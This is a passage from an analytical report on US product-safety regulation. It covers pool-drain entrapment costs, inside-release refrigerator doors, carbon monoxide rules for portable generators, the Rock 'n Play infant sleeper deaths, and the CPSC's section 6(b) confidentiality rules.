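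These numbers are tiny compared with the million covers of 2011, and some of the known faults are missing labels and instructions. But covers have a flow rating and a limited service life, so without a label the buyer can't tell whether a cover suits the pump or when to replace it. Many buyers are presumably homeowners, whom the Act protects mainly by controlling what is on sale. That protection is weaker when the seller is overseas and doesn't answer to the agency.

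### What it cost

Wasserman Schultz said that the Congressional Budget Office had expected the cost to be insignificant and that a bill of even $5,000 would be "a rare exception". Several cities faced much higher costs. Phoenix spent about $350,000 on 21 pools, or roughly $16,000 each. Seattle expected to pay about $10,000 a pool for parts alone. Dickinson, North Dakota, received a quote of $55,000 for one outdoor pool. These cities had enough trouble to attract reporters, so their costs are a poor guide to the average. A pool that already had two well-spaced drains might have needed only new covers.

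If the Act cost each of the 300,000 public pools between $1,000 and $16,000, the total was between $300 million and $4.8 billion. If it prevents one death a year for 20 years, each death prevented costs between $15 million and $240 million. Federal agencies at the time generally valued a prevented death at between $5 million and $8 million, so the Act looks like poor value even at the low end of the cost range.

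This calculation makes the Act look more cost-effective than it was in some ways. Only four of the 11 deaths before the deadline were in public places, where owners had to pay for refitting. At that rate, refitting could prevent about eight deaths in 20 years, at $37.5 million to $600 million each. Covers also wear out, so owners have to buy them more than once in that time. The calculation also attributes all of the improvement to the law, some of which might have happened anyway.

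The sum's largest omission is non-fatal injuries, and counting them would strengthen the case for the Act. The CPSC recorded 69 between 1999 and 2008. Most were probably minor, but a child who loses her intestines may need intravenous feeding and transplants for the rest of her life. The Lakey jury's award of $25 million gives a rough idea of the cost, although a jury award is not a careful measurement. The CPSC knew of 15 disembowelments in the 17 years from 1980 to 1996, most of them in public wading pools. At that rate there would be about 18 in 20 years. At $25 million each, preventing them would be worth about $440 million, more than the whole cost of the Act at $1,000 a pool. By 1999–2008, however, the rate had fallen to two in ten years, one of them fatal, which would reduce the figure to about $100 million.

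Whether the Act was worth its cost depends heavily on the average cost per pool. If that was close to $1,000, the Act may have been worth it, especially if better covers also saved children in home spas. If it was anywhere near $16,000, the costs exceeded the benefits, even with any reasonable allowance for injuries.

Critics add that the money could have saved more children if spent elsewhere. Tom Griffiths, who ran aquatic safety at Penn State's athletics department for more than two decades, thought that a law to teach children to swim "would have saved many more lives than changing the drain grates". The Act's findings cited the 761 drownings of 2004 without mentioning entrapment, which several people in the industry thought misleading. An average of 376 children under 15 drowned in pools and spas each year from 2021 to 2023, according to the CPSC (2026), so the Act did not solve the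 larger problem of drowning. Pool ladders seem to be a bigger hazard than drains ever were. *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman* cites 128 drownings of children under five between 2020 and 2025 in which the child reportedly climbed, or was believed to have climbed, a ladder into an above-ground or portable pool.

Supporters reply that much of the cost came from resistance and delay. Wasserman Schultz said the industry "continues to resist safety requirements" and that owners who had not made the repairs "quite simply, don't want to". That was unfair to the towns that had ordered covers months ahead and were still waiting. A stronger answer to Griffiths is that swimming lessons don't protect anyone from a drain. The boy who died in 2014 was a good swimmer in fairly shallow water. Parents can watch a toddler near a pool or put up a fence, but they can't see how strong the suction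 is behind a grate, and once a child is stuck they may not be strong enough to pull the child free.

Griffiths also proposed a cheaper version of the law that would have started with pools no more than five feet deep, since it is very hard to become trapped in deeper water. He thought entrapment was mainly a problem in hot tubs and wading pools. The CPSC's figures only partly support this. Six of the nine body entrapments it knew of from 1990 to 1996 were in spas and one was in a wading pool, but eight of the 11 deaths from 1999 to 2008 were in pools, a category that does not separate wading pools from deep ones. Still, starting with shallow water would have reached the toddlers at risk of disembowelment just as quickly and left more of the scarce covers for their pools. It might also have given laboratories time to get the flow ratings right.

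## Refrigerators and generators: changing the product or warning the user

Until the late 1950s, American refrigerators typically closed with a latch that opened only from the outside. A child who climbed in to hide could not get out once the door shut. The seal kept out air and the insulation muffled screams, so a child could suffocate a few yards from a parent. Portable generators also kill people who can't call for help. Their exhaust contains carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no colour or smell, which can leave people too confused to save themselves.

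Congress responded to the refrigerator deaths by requiring doors that open from the inside. For generators, the CPSC has required a warning label since 2007. It has also worked for almost twenty years on a rule that would change the generators themselves, but has not finished it.

### A door that opens from inside

California first tried to change what owners did. In 1951 the state made it illegal to discard a refrigerator where children could reach it, and a couple of years later it required people to remove the door or latch first, according to BuzzFeed. These laws did not protect children from refrigerators that families kept. In April 1958 three-year-old Linda Peterson suffocated in an old refrigerator stored in a shed behind her home in Pasadena. Her mother found her that night after a search of the neighbourhood, according to The Press' *Children Die In Refrigerators* (1958), a short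 newspaper item that also reported the deaths of two three-year-old boys in Montreal.

Congress passed the Refrigerator Safety Act, which became law on 2 August 1956 and took effect for new refrigerators in late October 1958. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition against transportation of refrigerators without safety devices* (1956), companies may not ship a household refrigerator across state lines unless it has a device that allows the door to be opened from the inside.

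The Code of Federal Regulations (1973) allows the device to work either by a push on the inside of the door or by the turn of a knob like an ordinary doorknob. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) requires the door to open with no more than 15 pounds of force applied anywhere along the latch edge, and a knob to turn in either direction with no more than 5 inch-pounds of torque.

Fifteen pounds is a little over half the weight of a typical two-year-old. But a child who pushes at the centre of the door needs about 30 pounds of force, because the centre is half as far from the hinges as the edge. If the knob is two inches across, 5 inch-pounds takes only 5 pounds of force at the rim. In practice, manufacturers switched to magnets, which hold the door against its seal but give way to a push.

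### What trapped children did

To write the standard, the government needed to know how a trapped toddler would behave. Bain, Faegre and Wyly (1958), from the federal Children's Bureau and the National Bureau of Standards, put 201 children aged two to five into a specially built enclosure. They tested six release devices, including two they developed during the study after watching the children.

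Of the children, 24% did nothing or made only a slight effort to get out, 39% made purposeful efforts, and 37% acted violently, not always in ways that could have helped them escape. When a device needed a push, 61% pushed. When there was something to grasp, 40% tried to turn it like a doorknob, 18% pulled it and 9% pushed it. Half of the five-year-olds made no outcry, compared with 6% of the two-year-olds. Three-quarters of the children were out within three minutes, by themselves or with help, and 11% needed some help to calm down afterwards. Bertram (2008), in *Research ethics*, quoted the study's abstract and doubted that a modern ethics committee would approve the work.

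Whether a child escaped depended on the device and on the child's age, size and behaviour. Children whose parents had less schooling escaped more often, which is hard to explain and may be chance. The comparison between devices was probably also rough. If about 33 children tried each one, the margin of error on each escape rate is up to 17 percentage points.

The broader result holds regardless of small differences. A handle that had to be pulled would have failed most of the children, while a doorknob suited what many of them already did. A door that opens when pushed also helps because a panicking child may kick it open without understanding how it works.

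Even so, an inside release is not a full built-in safeguard, because the child still has to operate it. The quarter of children in the study who barely moved might have died behind any of the six devices. Some may only have been waiting for an adult, and a child in a real refrigerator would have longer to try. But the study gave no reason to assume that every child would eventually push.

### What happened after the Act

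Deaths fell after the Act, according to *Helping to Prevent Child Entrapment in Household Refrigerators*, an article from the standards organisation UL Standards & Engagement. State disposal laws and publicity may also have helped, so the fall alone does not show how much the new doors contributed.

Accidents with other appliances are better evidence. A later CPSC alert described suffocations in latch-type freezers, clothes dryers, picnic coolers and the ice boxes of campers, as well as in old refrigerators. Most of the victims were between four and seven, and many had been playing hide-and-seek. In every case the door was hard to push open from inside. These examples don't show how many lives the Act saved, but they make it hard to believe that children had simply stopped hiding in appliances.

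The Act also worked slowly, because it applied only to new refrigerators. Public pools had a year to replace their old drain covers, but nobody had to replace a latched refrigerator, even though the latch made it easy to recognise. A family could use one for twenty years and then leave it in a garage for another twenty. Decades later, CPSC's *The Purposes of the RSA* warned that many latched refrigerators were still in use and would become dangerous when their owners discarded or stored them carelessly.

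The CPSC now regards the requirement as out of date. In 2019 it stopped requiring certain certificates for refrigerators that carried a safety mark under the voluntary standard, according to FreightWaves' *New rules to roll out for strollers, fridges*. In August 2025 it directed its staff to start rescinding "Eisenhower-era refrigerator safety mandates", because companies had not made the models covered for more than fifty years. Magnetic seals work well, so manufacturers have little reason to bring back the old latch. But the requirement costs them almost nothing to meet, and it would still cover a new design, such as a door with an electronic lock. The Act was still in the U.S. Code in July 2026, and only Congress can repeal it.

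### Carbon monoxide from generators

A portable generator burns gasoline or propane to make electricity, and people often use one after a storm cuts off the power. It can give off hundreds of times as much carbon monoxide as a car. The gas binds to haemoglobin in the blood, taking the place of oxygen. A throbbing headache and nausea are likely when it occupies about a quarter of a person's haemoglobin, and vomiting and impaired thinking are likely at around a third. Someone who is asleep may never notice these symptoms.

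The CPSC's proposed rule *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023) reports at least 1,332 deaths from 2004 to 2021, or 74 a year. The average for 2017 to 2019 was 85. Doctors and hospitals treated an estimated 78,000 other people over the same 18 years. These deaths are about ten times as common as those from window-blind cords, but an individual owner is still very unlikely to see one. Americans had about 21.5 million generators in 2021, so 85 deaths a year is one for every 250,000 machines, or one for every 23,000 over a generator's expected life of 11 years.

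### What the danger label achieved

Since 2007, the CPSC has required generators to carry a label warning that running one indoors can kill within minutes. The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA) and the engine maker Briggs & Stratton argued that the death rate had fallen since then. The agency replied that it saw "no obvious and consistent reduction". Generators killed 103 people in 2005, before the label was required, and the count for 2020 had already reached 103 with reports still coming in.

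The manufacturers were discussing a death rate, but the CPSC answered with a number of deaths. If Americans owned many more generators in 2020 than in 2005, the same number of deaths would mean a lower rate. Storms also make the two years harder to compare. Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, and in a bad storm season people use more generators, and people who have never run one buy them. Nobody knows how many people would have died in the same storms without the label.

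The label may have prevented some deaths, but it left most of the problem unsolved. Generators last about 11 years, so most of those in use by 2018 should have carried the label, yet deaths around that time were above the long-term average. Investigators recorded a generator running outdoors in only 79 of the 1,332 deaths (6%). Most of the rest presumably involved generators in houses, garages and other enclosed spaces, where the label warns against using them. The owners may have worried about rain or theft, or thought an open garage door provided enough ventilation.

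A warning also works only if the user notices it, reads it, believes it, remembers it during a power cut and has somewhere safer to put the machine. If four in five people pass each step, only about a third will pass all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real proportions are unknown, but any notice has the same weakness, including those that chatbots display. Many people at risk from a generator may also never see its label. The 1,332 people died in 1,009 incidents, so at least 323 of them died alongside somebody else, and they may have been asleep in another room when that person started the engine.

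### Cleaner engines and automatic shutoffs

The CPSC began its generator rulemaking in December 2006. It paid the University of Alabama to build a prototype with lower emissions and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test generators in the garage of a test house.

Carbon monoxide forms when fuel burns without enough oxygen. A simple carburettor often gives the engine more fuel than the air can burn completely. Electronic fuel injection can use an exhaust sensor to correct the mixture continuously, and a catalyst can turn much of the remaining carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide. In November 2016 the commission proposed limits of 75 grams an hour for the smallest engines, 150 for larger engines with one cylinder and 300 for those with two, according to Safety+Health's *CPSC extends comment period for rule on portable generators*. The limits would have cut emissions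 by about 75% for the smallest generators and 90% for the two largest classes.

The manufacturers preferred to keep the engine unchanged and add a sensor that stops it when carbon monoxide builds up. In 2018 the PGMA included this shutoff in its voluntary standard, G300. The same year Underwriters Laboratories, a safety-testing organisation, published a stricter standard, UL 2201, which requires both a cleaner engine and a shutoff.

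| | G300 (2018) | UL 2201 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Emission limit | None | 150 grams an hour |
| Shutoff at a single reading of | 800 parts per million | 400 parts per million |
| Shutoff at a ten-minute average of | 400 parts per million | 150 parts per million |
| Modelled deaths, out of 511 | 69 | Fewer than 1 |
| Modelled survivors needing hospital care | 54 | 3 |
| Estimated compliance in 2022 | 30% | 5% |

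The CPSC supplied the estimates in the last three rows. The 30% includes the 5% of generators that met the emission limit in UL 2201.

A rough calculation shows how the two methods work together. Suppose a large one-cylinder generator runs in a closed 2,000-cubic-foot garage with even mixing and no leaks. If 150 grams of carbon monoxide an hour is a 90% cut, an ordinary generator of this size emits about 1,500 grams an hour. The concentration then rises by almost 400 parts per million (ppm) every minute, and a G300 shutoff stops the engine after about two minutes. With a cleaner engine, the concentration rises by about 40 ppm a minute, and the UL 2201 shutoff stops it after about ten minutes. Either system should work well in a closed garage.

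The shutoff works less well when air carries carbon monoxide away from the sensor and into the house. NIST ran two G300 generators in an attached garage with the main door fully open, and neither shut off. One ran for five and a half hours until it ran out of fuel, and by then the house had enough carbon monoxide to give anyone inside severe headaches and impair their thinking. An operator stopped the other after almost eight hours. A G300 generator running outside, near a home, has also killed three people. In these cases, only an engine that emits less carbon monoxide reduces the danger.

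To estimate how many deaths each standard would prevent, CPSC and NIST staff used computers to simulate 511 fatal poisonings that happened in and around homes from 2004 to 2012. They ran about 140,000 simulations, using 37 model houses, three detached garages and 28 kinds of weather. Generators that met G300 would have prevented 87% of the deaths, and those that met UL 2201 would have prevented nearly all of them.

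Both results are probably too optimistic. The staff assumed that every shutoff worked, and generators ran outdoors in fewer than 2% of the simulated deaths, compared with 6% of the real ones. A shutoff also has to act early, because the level of carbon monoxide in the blood can keep rising for hours after the engine stops. In November 2026, Consumer Reports flagged an A-iPower generator whose shutoff had failed (O'Neill, 2026, *Consumer Reports Just Found A Major Safety Issue With This Inverter Generator*). One faulty model is little evidence of how often shutoffs fail, but if 5% failed, the 87% would drop to about 82%.

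UL 2201 did not require the shutoff to monitor itself or resist tampering, but G300 required both. In 2023 the commission therefore proposed a rule that combined UL 2201's emission limit and shutoff levels with a modified version of G300's reliability requirements.

### The manufacturers' case

The manufacturers could fairly say they acted faster than the government. They published a standard with a shutoff 17 months after the 2016 proposal, while the CPSC didn't propose one until 2023. They were also right that the CPSC had neglected shutoffs in 2016, which it in effect conceded by adding them later. But the threat of regulation probably helped, since the PGMA's committee began work on carbon monoxide in late 2016, around the time the CPSC published its proposal.

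Generator manufacturers' main technical objection concerns heat. *Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association Voices Concerns Over Proposed Regulatory Changes* warns that the emission limit could push exhaust temperatures above 1,000°F and start house fires. It also predicts higher prices and shortages. The CPSC answered that companies already sold generators that met the limit, or appeared to, and had found ways to manage the heat. A safe, clean generator is therefore possible, but more than a hundred manufacturers might still be unable to redesign their machines safely in the 180 days the commission proposed.

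The manufacturers also feared that people who heard about cleaner engines would feel safe running them indoors. The shutoff is a good safeguard against this as long as it works. But the CPSC acknowledged that a faulty sensor could stop a generator during a power cut, when someone may depend on it.

Whether the voluntary standard was enough depended partly on how many companies followed it. The PGMA said that over 68% of the generators its members shipped met the G300 shutoff requirement at the end of 2022, while CPSC staff estimated 30% for the whole market. Both figures could be right if the members sold about 44% of all generators and nobody else complied (0.68 × 0.44 ≈ 0.30). If the members sold 70%, the combined share of the ten largest firms, at least 48% of all generators would have met the requirement. The agency's estimate may therefore have been too low, but it also objected that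 G300 was less effective than UL 2201, as a CPSC spokesperson told the trade publication Power Progress.

Agency staff expected the rule to prevent 2,148 deaths over 30 years, at a total cost of $4.63 billion. That is about $2.2 million per death prevented, before counting any injuries prevented, compared with at least $15 million for the pool-drain law. Even when staff assumed that 80% of new generators already met G300, the rule's estimated benefits were 3.6 times its costs.

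These figures depend on the value staff placed on preventing a death, which works out at about $13.7 million. In August 2025 the CPSC rescinded its guidance on this value, saying it inflated the benefits of regulation. But even if the value were halved, the benefits in the main estimate would still be about four times the costs. The more serious objection is that some poorer households might go without a generator because of the higher price. The average cost was $39 a machine after discounting, or about 4% of the average price, but for the cheapest generators the increase could be as much as 23%.

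### The rule in 2026

The CPSC withdrew other pending rules in August 2025 but kept the generator proposal. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* in that autumn's regulatory agenda still listed the proposal at the final-rule stage. Staff had already redacted the data behind the 2023 proposal, and as the next step they planned to send the commission a notice in May 2026 that would release the data. This was presumably because the court in the window-blind case had faulted the commission for withholding its incident reports. Staff were also considering whether the commission should adopt the UL and PGMA standards.

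CPSC's *Federal Register Notices*, the agency's list of its official publications, shows no notice about generators between 20 April and 6 August 2026. By then, the PGMA had revised G300. In its *Standards Update Notice* (2024), the testing company Intertek gave manufacturers until 1 January 2026 to meet the new version or lose Intertek's certification.

The agency still relies mainly on advice to protect generator owners. CPSC's *Hurricane Isaias Warning* (2026), issued on 9 October, urged people in the storm's path to protect their families from carbon monoxide. The warning costs little and may save lives, but like the label, it depends on people remembering it after the power fails.

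### How far the comparison goes

The histories of refrigerators and generators are not a fair test of whether changing a product works better than warning its users, though they suggest that it does. Warning two-year-olds not to climb into refrigerators was never a serious option. The mechanical fix was also unusually easy, because a magnet keeps food cold as well as a latch does. A generator makes carbon monoxide whenever it runs, and its owner can put it in a dangerous place or restart it there after it shuts off. Generator deaths also rise and fall with the weather.

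It would be fairer to compare generators with and without shutoffs in the same storms. The CPSC estimates that about 9% of the generators in use in 2022 met G300. These would cause seven or eight of every 85 deaths if they were as dangerous as the rest, but only about one if the simulations are right. The difference would be hard to see in a single year, but it should become clear over several years as more of these machines are used. The CPSC already investigates nearly every generator death, so it could make the comparison by recording whether each machine had a shutoff and whether it worked.

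## Infant sleepers and the secrecy of injury reports

Generator deaths are fairly easy to recognise because doctors can detect carbon monoxide in a victim's blood, but an autopsy often finds nothing when a baby dies asleep. About 100 babies reportedly died in the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play, a padded sleeper that held a baby on its back at an angle of 30 degrees. Fisher-Price began selling it in the United States in 2009 and recalled all 4.7 million in April 2019. By then, the company and the CPSC had known of more than a dozen deaths for over a year, but they did not publicly link the deaths to the product until a week before the recall.

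### Sixty-two babies and one doctor

Linda Chapman, a designer at Fisher-Price, proposed the Rock 'n Play sleeper in 2008. Her own son had slept badly as a baby, and his paediatrician had suggested raising his head. Some doctors then believed this prevented acid reflux, but later research disproved this. The American Academy of Pediatrics already advised parents to put babies to sleep on their backs on a firm crib mattress. In 2006 a study in the British Medical Journal had warned that babies who slept in car seats, which are slightly steeper than the Rock 'n Play, could develop life-threatening breathing problems.

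Fisher-Price's internal safety committee said three times between August 2008 and February 2009 that the company needed to research the baby's position, according to *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a House Committee on Oversight and Reform staff report based on company documents and interviews. The company never completed any research showing that the incline was safe. Kitty Pilarz, who chaired the safety committee, told investigators that "you don't see research saying things are safe". Researchers do mostly study suspected dangers, but no other company was selling an inclined product for all-night sleep, so the lack of studies showing harm was very weak evidence of safety.

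The company consulted one doctor, Gary Deegear, a family doctor rather than a paediatrician. When an employee asked whether a small baby might slide down and become "scrunched-up", Deegear replied that babies spend their whole time in the womb that way. But a baby in the womb gets oxygen through the umbilical cord and doesn't need an open airway. Pilarz found the remark unusual, but the company did not check it with anyone else. She had phoned her own paediatricians and did not think they had called back.

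Parents tested the sleeper at home with 62 babies in 2009, which Pilarz said was more than usual. By the rule of three, a test of that size with no deaths could rule out only a death rate above about 1 in 20.

### How an incline can suffocate a baby

A young baby has a heavy head and a weak neck. On an incline, the head can fall forward until the chin rests on the chest, which bends the soft airway and can close it. In October 2011, a mother found that her two-month-old son had stopped breathing in a Rock 'n Play. She thought his head had dropped onto his chest. He started breathing again when she picked him up.

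Older babies can also roll over. The CPSC paid Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, $248,000 to study this. Her team found that babies lying face down in inclined sleepers had to work their abdominal muscles much harder than on a flat surface, so they would probably tire sooner. Measurements of oxygen in their blood also pointed to a higher risk of suffocation. The team found some evidence, though less, that the curled posture made it easier to roll over.

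A baby who rolls over on a firm, flat mattress can often turn its head to breathe, but the soft back and sides of a sleeper can press against the nose and mouth even when the head turns. Keenan Overton told News4Jax (*Deaths linked to potentially dangerous products aren't always made public*, 2019) that in December 2017 he found his five-month-old son Ezra dead with his face pressed into the back of the sleeper.

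### Early warnings

In 2010 the CPSC proposed to limit the angle of infant sleep products to five degrees. Fisher-Price objected, and the agency left inclined sleepers out of the rule and suggested a voluntary standard for them instead. A Fisher-Price engineer led the ASTM committee that wrote it. The 2015 standard set a limit of 30 degrees, the angle of Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play. CPSC officials recalled that the committee had started from the 45-degree limit for car seats and subtracted a safety margin, even though doctors advised against letting babies sleep in car seats.

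Regulators in other countries were stricter. In June 2010 the Australian consumer regulator told Fisher-Price that promoting the product for sleep contradicted accepted advice. Canada's health department would let the company sell it only as a "soother". Fisher-Price surveyed 327 expectant mothers, found that they were much keener to buy a "sleeper", and stopped selling the product in Canada in July 2011. Reviewers for Britain's Royal College of Midwives said babies should spend no more than two hours a day in it, and only for play. These critics could compare the design with what doctors already knew about safe sleep, so they didn't need a count of deaths.

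Roy Benaroch, an American paediatrician, wrote to Fisher-Price in February 2013 that using its infant sleeper for routine sleep was unsafe. The company replied that the sleeper met all applicable standards and that worried parents should ask their paediatricians.

### Why the deaths did not stand out

The first death Fisher-Price learned of was that of a 15-week-old baby in September 2011. The autopsy found no specific cause, so the official cause was sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the term for a baby's death that remains unexplained after investigation. The company heard about it in December 2012, tried twice to contact the person who had reported it, and closed the case.

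Suffocation against soft fabric often leaves no marks, so an autopsy may not distinguish it from SIDS. SIDS is also most common between two and four months of age, when many babies were using the sleeper. About 3,500 American babies a year die suddenly and unexpectedly, a total that includes SIDS and accidental suffocation in bed. Chance alone moves that number by about 60 in either direction, so the Rock 'n Play deaths, at about ten a year, could not have shown up in national statistics. To connect the deaths to the sleeper, someone had to record which product each baby was sleeping in and then put the cases together.

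### What the company had to report

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act is meant to bring such cases to the CPSC. A company must notify the agency if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. It must report within 24 hours, according to CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*, though a company that is truly unsure may first take a reasonable time to investigate. The duty can begin with the first report of a hazard. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a company can report a problem while denying that its product is defective.

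Fisher-Price sent the CPSC reports of 15 deaths that occurred between September 2011 and January 2018. On 6 February 2018 the agency asked for a full report. In that report, the company said that one death had involved a different product, and it denied that the Rock 'n Play had caused or contributed to the other 14. On the day the report arrived, Carol Cave, a senior CPSC official, learned that her staff now counted 17 deaths and wrote, "Holy cow! We need to discuss this."

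That April, the company presented an analysis by the consulting firm Exponent, which concluded that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib or bassinet. CPSC staff disagreed. Exponent had estimated the number of cribs partly from sales, but families hand cribs down and buy them second-hand. Counting too few cribs makes each one look more dangerous. Still, the staff did not think they had enough data to call the Rock 'n Play a substantial hazard, so they commissioned Mannen's study.

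### What the CPSC could tell parents

On 31 May 2018 the CPSC warned that babies had died in "inclined sleep products" and told parents to use the restraints. It did not name the Rock 'n Play, because of section 6(b) of the same Act.

Before the commission publishes information that would let the public identify a manufacturer, it must normally give the company 15 days' notice and a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair. If the company disputes the accuracy, the commission must give another five days' notice before publishing, and the company can ask a court to block publication. The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) further restricts the release of reports that companies file under section 15(b). The commission can release them only if it has begun a case against the product, has accepted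 a settlement, has the company's consent, or publishes a finding that public health and safety require it.

Such a finding also lets the commission shorten the notice periods. Another exception applies when a product appears to violate a safety rule. But no mandatory rule limited a sleeper's angle, so the commission could not use that exception for the Rock 'n Play's incline.

### The mistake that led to the recall

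In early 2019 Consumer Reports asked the CPSC for data on injuries and deaths, and the agency forgot to remove the names of manufacturers and products. It had been making similar mistakes since 2017. In all, it sent protected information about more than 11,000 companies to 29 recipients, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Who Does the CPSC Protect?*

With the names included, the magazine's reporter, Rachel Rabkin Peachman, could sort the deaths by product. She found at least 19 in the Rock 'n Play and similar sleepers made by Kids II, and more than a dozen others by searching lawsuits and interviewing families and experts. According to Consumer Reports' *CR statement regarding CPSC information disclosure*, the CPSC asked the magazine to destroy the data and an official asked it not to publish the story, but the magazine refused.

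On 1 April Consumer Reports asked the CPSC for comment. The same day, the agency sent Fisher-Price a draft warning that named the Rock 'n Play and gave the company 24 hours to respond. On 4 April Fisher-Price offered a recall that would stop sales but send existing owners only a new warning label. The CPSC insisted on negotiating a refund. The public warning came out on 5 April and the Consumer Reports article on 8 April. On 12 April the company and the agency announced a full recall with refunds.

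House investigators concluded that without the mistake the product might still have been on sale in 2021. That is possible but hard to prove. Robert Kaye, the CPSC's head of compliance, said that Mannen's early results and new reports of deaths had also prompted the warning. These might eventually have led to a recall. But the agency had been studying the product for over a year, and it issued the warning on the day a journalist called.

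### Counting the deaths

| Date | Source of the count | Deaths in the Rock 'n Play |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Fisher-Price's report to the CPSC | 14 |
| February 2018 | CPSC staff, internally | 17 |
| 5 April 2019 | Public warning | 10 (rollovers since 2015 only) |
| 8 April 2019 | Consumer Reports | 32 |
| 12 April 2019 | Recall announcement | Over 30 |
| January 2023 | Second recall announcement | About 100 |

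The CPSC received reports of about 70 of the deaths in the last count after the recall, and at least eight of those babies died after it, according to CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock 'n Play Sleepers*. So at the time of the recall, another 60 or so babies may already have died without being counted in the official total. Fisher-Price said it could not confirm the circumstances of some cases, or even that the product was a Rock 'n Play.

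Many owners never hear about a recall or ignore it, and deaths continued after this one. A consumer group later surveyed 376 childcare centres in three states and found that one in ten of those caring for babies under a year old still used inclined sleepers.

Thirty deaths among 4.7 million sleepers is one for every 157,000 sold. Using the later total of 100, it is one for every 47,000. These rates don't measure the risk to each baby, because a sleeper may have been used for three siblings or not at all, and babies' use ranged from two naps to every night for months. The death counts also don't show how many deaths the sleeper caused, since some deaths never reached the CPSC and some of the babies might have died in a crib too.

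Such a figure can also make a dangerous product look safe. About 1 in 1,100 American babies dies suddenly and unexpectedly, a rate forty times higher than the Rock 'n Play's, but the two rates aren't comparable. The national rate covers every place a baby sleeps during its first year, while the sleeper's includes only deaths that somebody connected with the product. A fair comparison would need the number of deaths per hour of sleep in the Rock 'n Play and in flat cribs, among babies of the same age, and nobody had recorded how many hours babies slept in each.

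### The company's defence and the ban

The House report, which Democratic staff prepared for the committee's chairwoman, Carolyn Maloney, accused Fisher-Price of ignoring warnings while earning at least $200 million from the sleeper. It also blamed a system that let the company sell a new kind of infant product without showing it was safe. When Fisher-Price recalled the sleeper, it had said that it stood by the product's safety and was acting because people had used it "contrary to warnings, instructions", according to WHYY's *Dozens of deaths prompt Fisher-Price recall of 4.7 million sleepers*. In *Chairwoman Maloney Opening Statement*, Maloney said that employees had admitted knowing about the deaths, but that Mattel, Fisher-Price's parent company, maintained that its product was not the problem.

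The defence has some basis, since many of the babies who rolled over were not strapped in, and some had extra bedding or medical conditions. But Fisher-Price sold the product for all-night sleep, and it could expect exhausted parents to sometimes skip a strap, just as Sta-Rite could expect some pool-drain covers to come loose. The straps also would not have stopped a small baby's head from falling forward.

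In June 2021, days before the House hearing, the CPSC approved a rule that effectively banned inclined sleepers. Congress went further with the Safe Sleep for Babies Act, which became law in May 2022. The act banned the manufacture and sale of padded crib bumpers, and of sleep products for babies up to a year old with a surface inclined by more than ten degrees, from 12 November 2022. The incline limit covers only products that companies intend, market or design for sleep, so a rocker sold for awake babies can be steeper, although babies fall asleep in rockers too. Consumer Reports knew of at least 14 deaths linked to rockers by mid-2022.

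### The argument over section 6(b)

False alarms are a danger with infant products. If 1% of babies slept in a harmless bassinet, about 35 of them would die suddenly each year at the background rate. Publishing this number with the brand name could ruin the manufacturer and might lead parents to choose something less safe. Section 6(b) gives the company a chance to point out the error before publication. Alan Schoem, who ran the CPSC's compliance office from 1997 to 2004, adds in *Section 6(b) Myths and Facts* (2021) that confidentiality encourages companies to report problems. He argues that the agency already had the power to warn parents about the Rock 'n Play. It could have published a safety finding, or sued for a recall, as it did about 12 times during his tenure.

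Supporters of repeal say that section 6(b) leads to long negotiations and vague warnings like the one in May 2018. David Friedman, a former acting head of the federal car-safety agency, called the section "a dangerous anomaly" and said his agency could press for the recall of millions of Takata airbags because it was free to share what it knew. Some of the delay comes from the CPSC's own rules for applying the section, adopted in 1983, which are stricter than the law requires, according to *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric on Passage of the Supplemental Notice* (Hoehn-Saric, 2023).

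Schoem is right that the law allowed a faster warning. The commission used the 24-hour procedure in April 2019, and Congress had not changed the law since the vague alert of 2018. But that procedure helps only once the commission is convinced a warning is urgent. In 2018 its staff were still unsure, as they often will be about a rare hazard, and under section 6(b) the commission usually stays silent when it is unsure.

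Access to the underlying records matters as well as warnings. Consumer Reports found so many deaths because it had those records with the names attached and could add cases that the agency had missed. In 2008 Congress created a public database where people can report harm from named products, but it excludes companies' section 15(b) reports. The House report recommended repealing section 6(b) and publishing all known deaths and serious injuries by product. Publishing the records without the agency's conclusions would still expose companies to unfair suspicion, so the database would need to include the number of people using each product, where known, and the number of deaths expected by chance.

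In 2021, after a dispute over Peloton treadmills, Democratic congresswoman Jan Schakowsky and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to repeal the section. They introduced another in 2023 (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Blumenthal Introduce Legislation to Strengthen CPSC's Power to Warn Consumers*, 2023). Neither bill became law. The CPSC proposed loosening its own rules in 2014 and 2023 but withdrew both proposals in August 2025 (CPSC, Federal Register, 2025).

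Peter Feldman, now the CPSC's acting chairman, has long denied that section 6(b) is a "gag rule". Feldman (2023), in *CPSC Proves Once Again that Section 6(b) is not a Gag Rule*, counted 25 warnings that the agency had issued in two years without a company's agreement, compared with few or none from 2013 to 2016, when the Rock 'n Play was on sale. The CPSC (2026) reports that it issued a record number in 2025. These counts are good evidence that the law permits quick warnings, but weaker evidence that the agency would act quickly against a large American company, since some of the recent warnings, like the one about Asixxsix drain covers, concerned overseas sellers that had not agreed to a recall.

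Schakowsky's latest bill, introduced with Representative Kevin Mullin on 20 November 2026, would raise the penalties for breaking safety laws (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection*, 2026). Higher penalties could make companies report deaths to the CPSC sooner, but they would not make those reports public.

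## Check-ins for people who work alone

Injury reports help only after the harm is done. Some employers and transport regulators use check-ins to find out sooner when someone working alone is in trouble. A check-in is a scheduled test of whether the person is safe or attentive, with a set response if they don't answer adequately.

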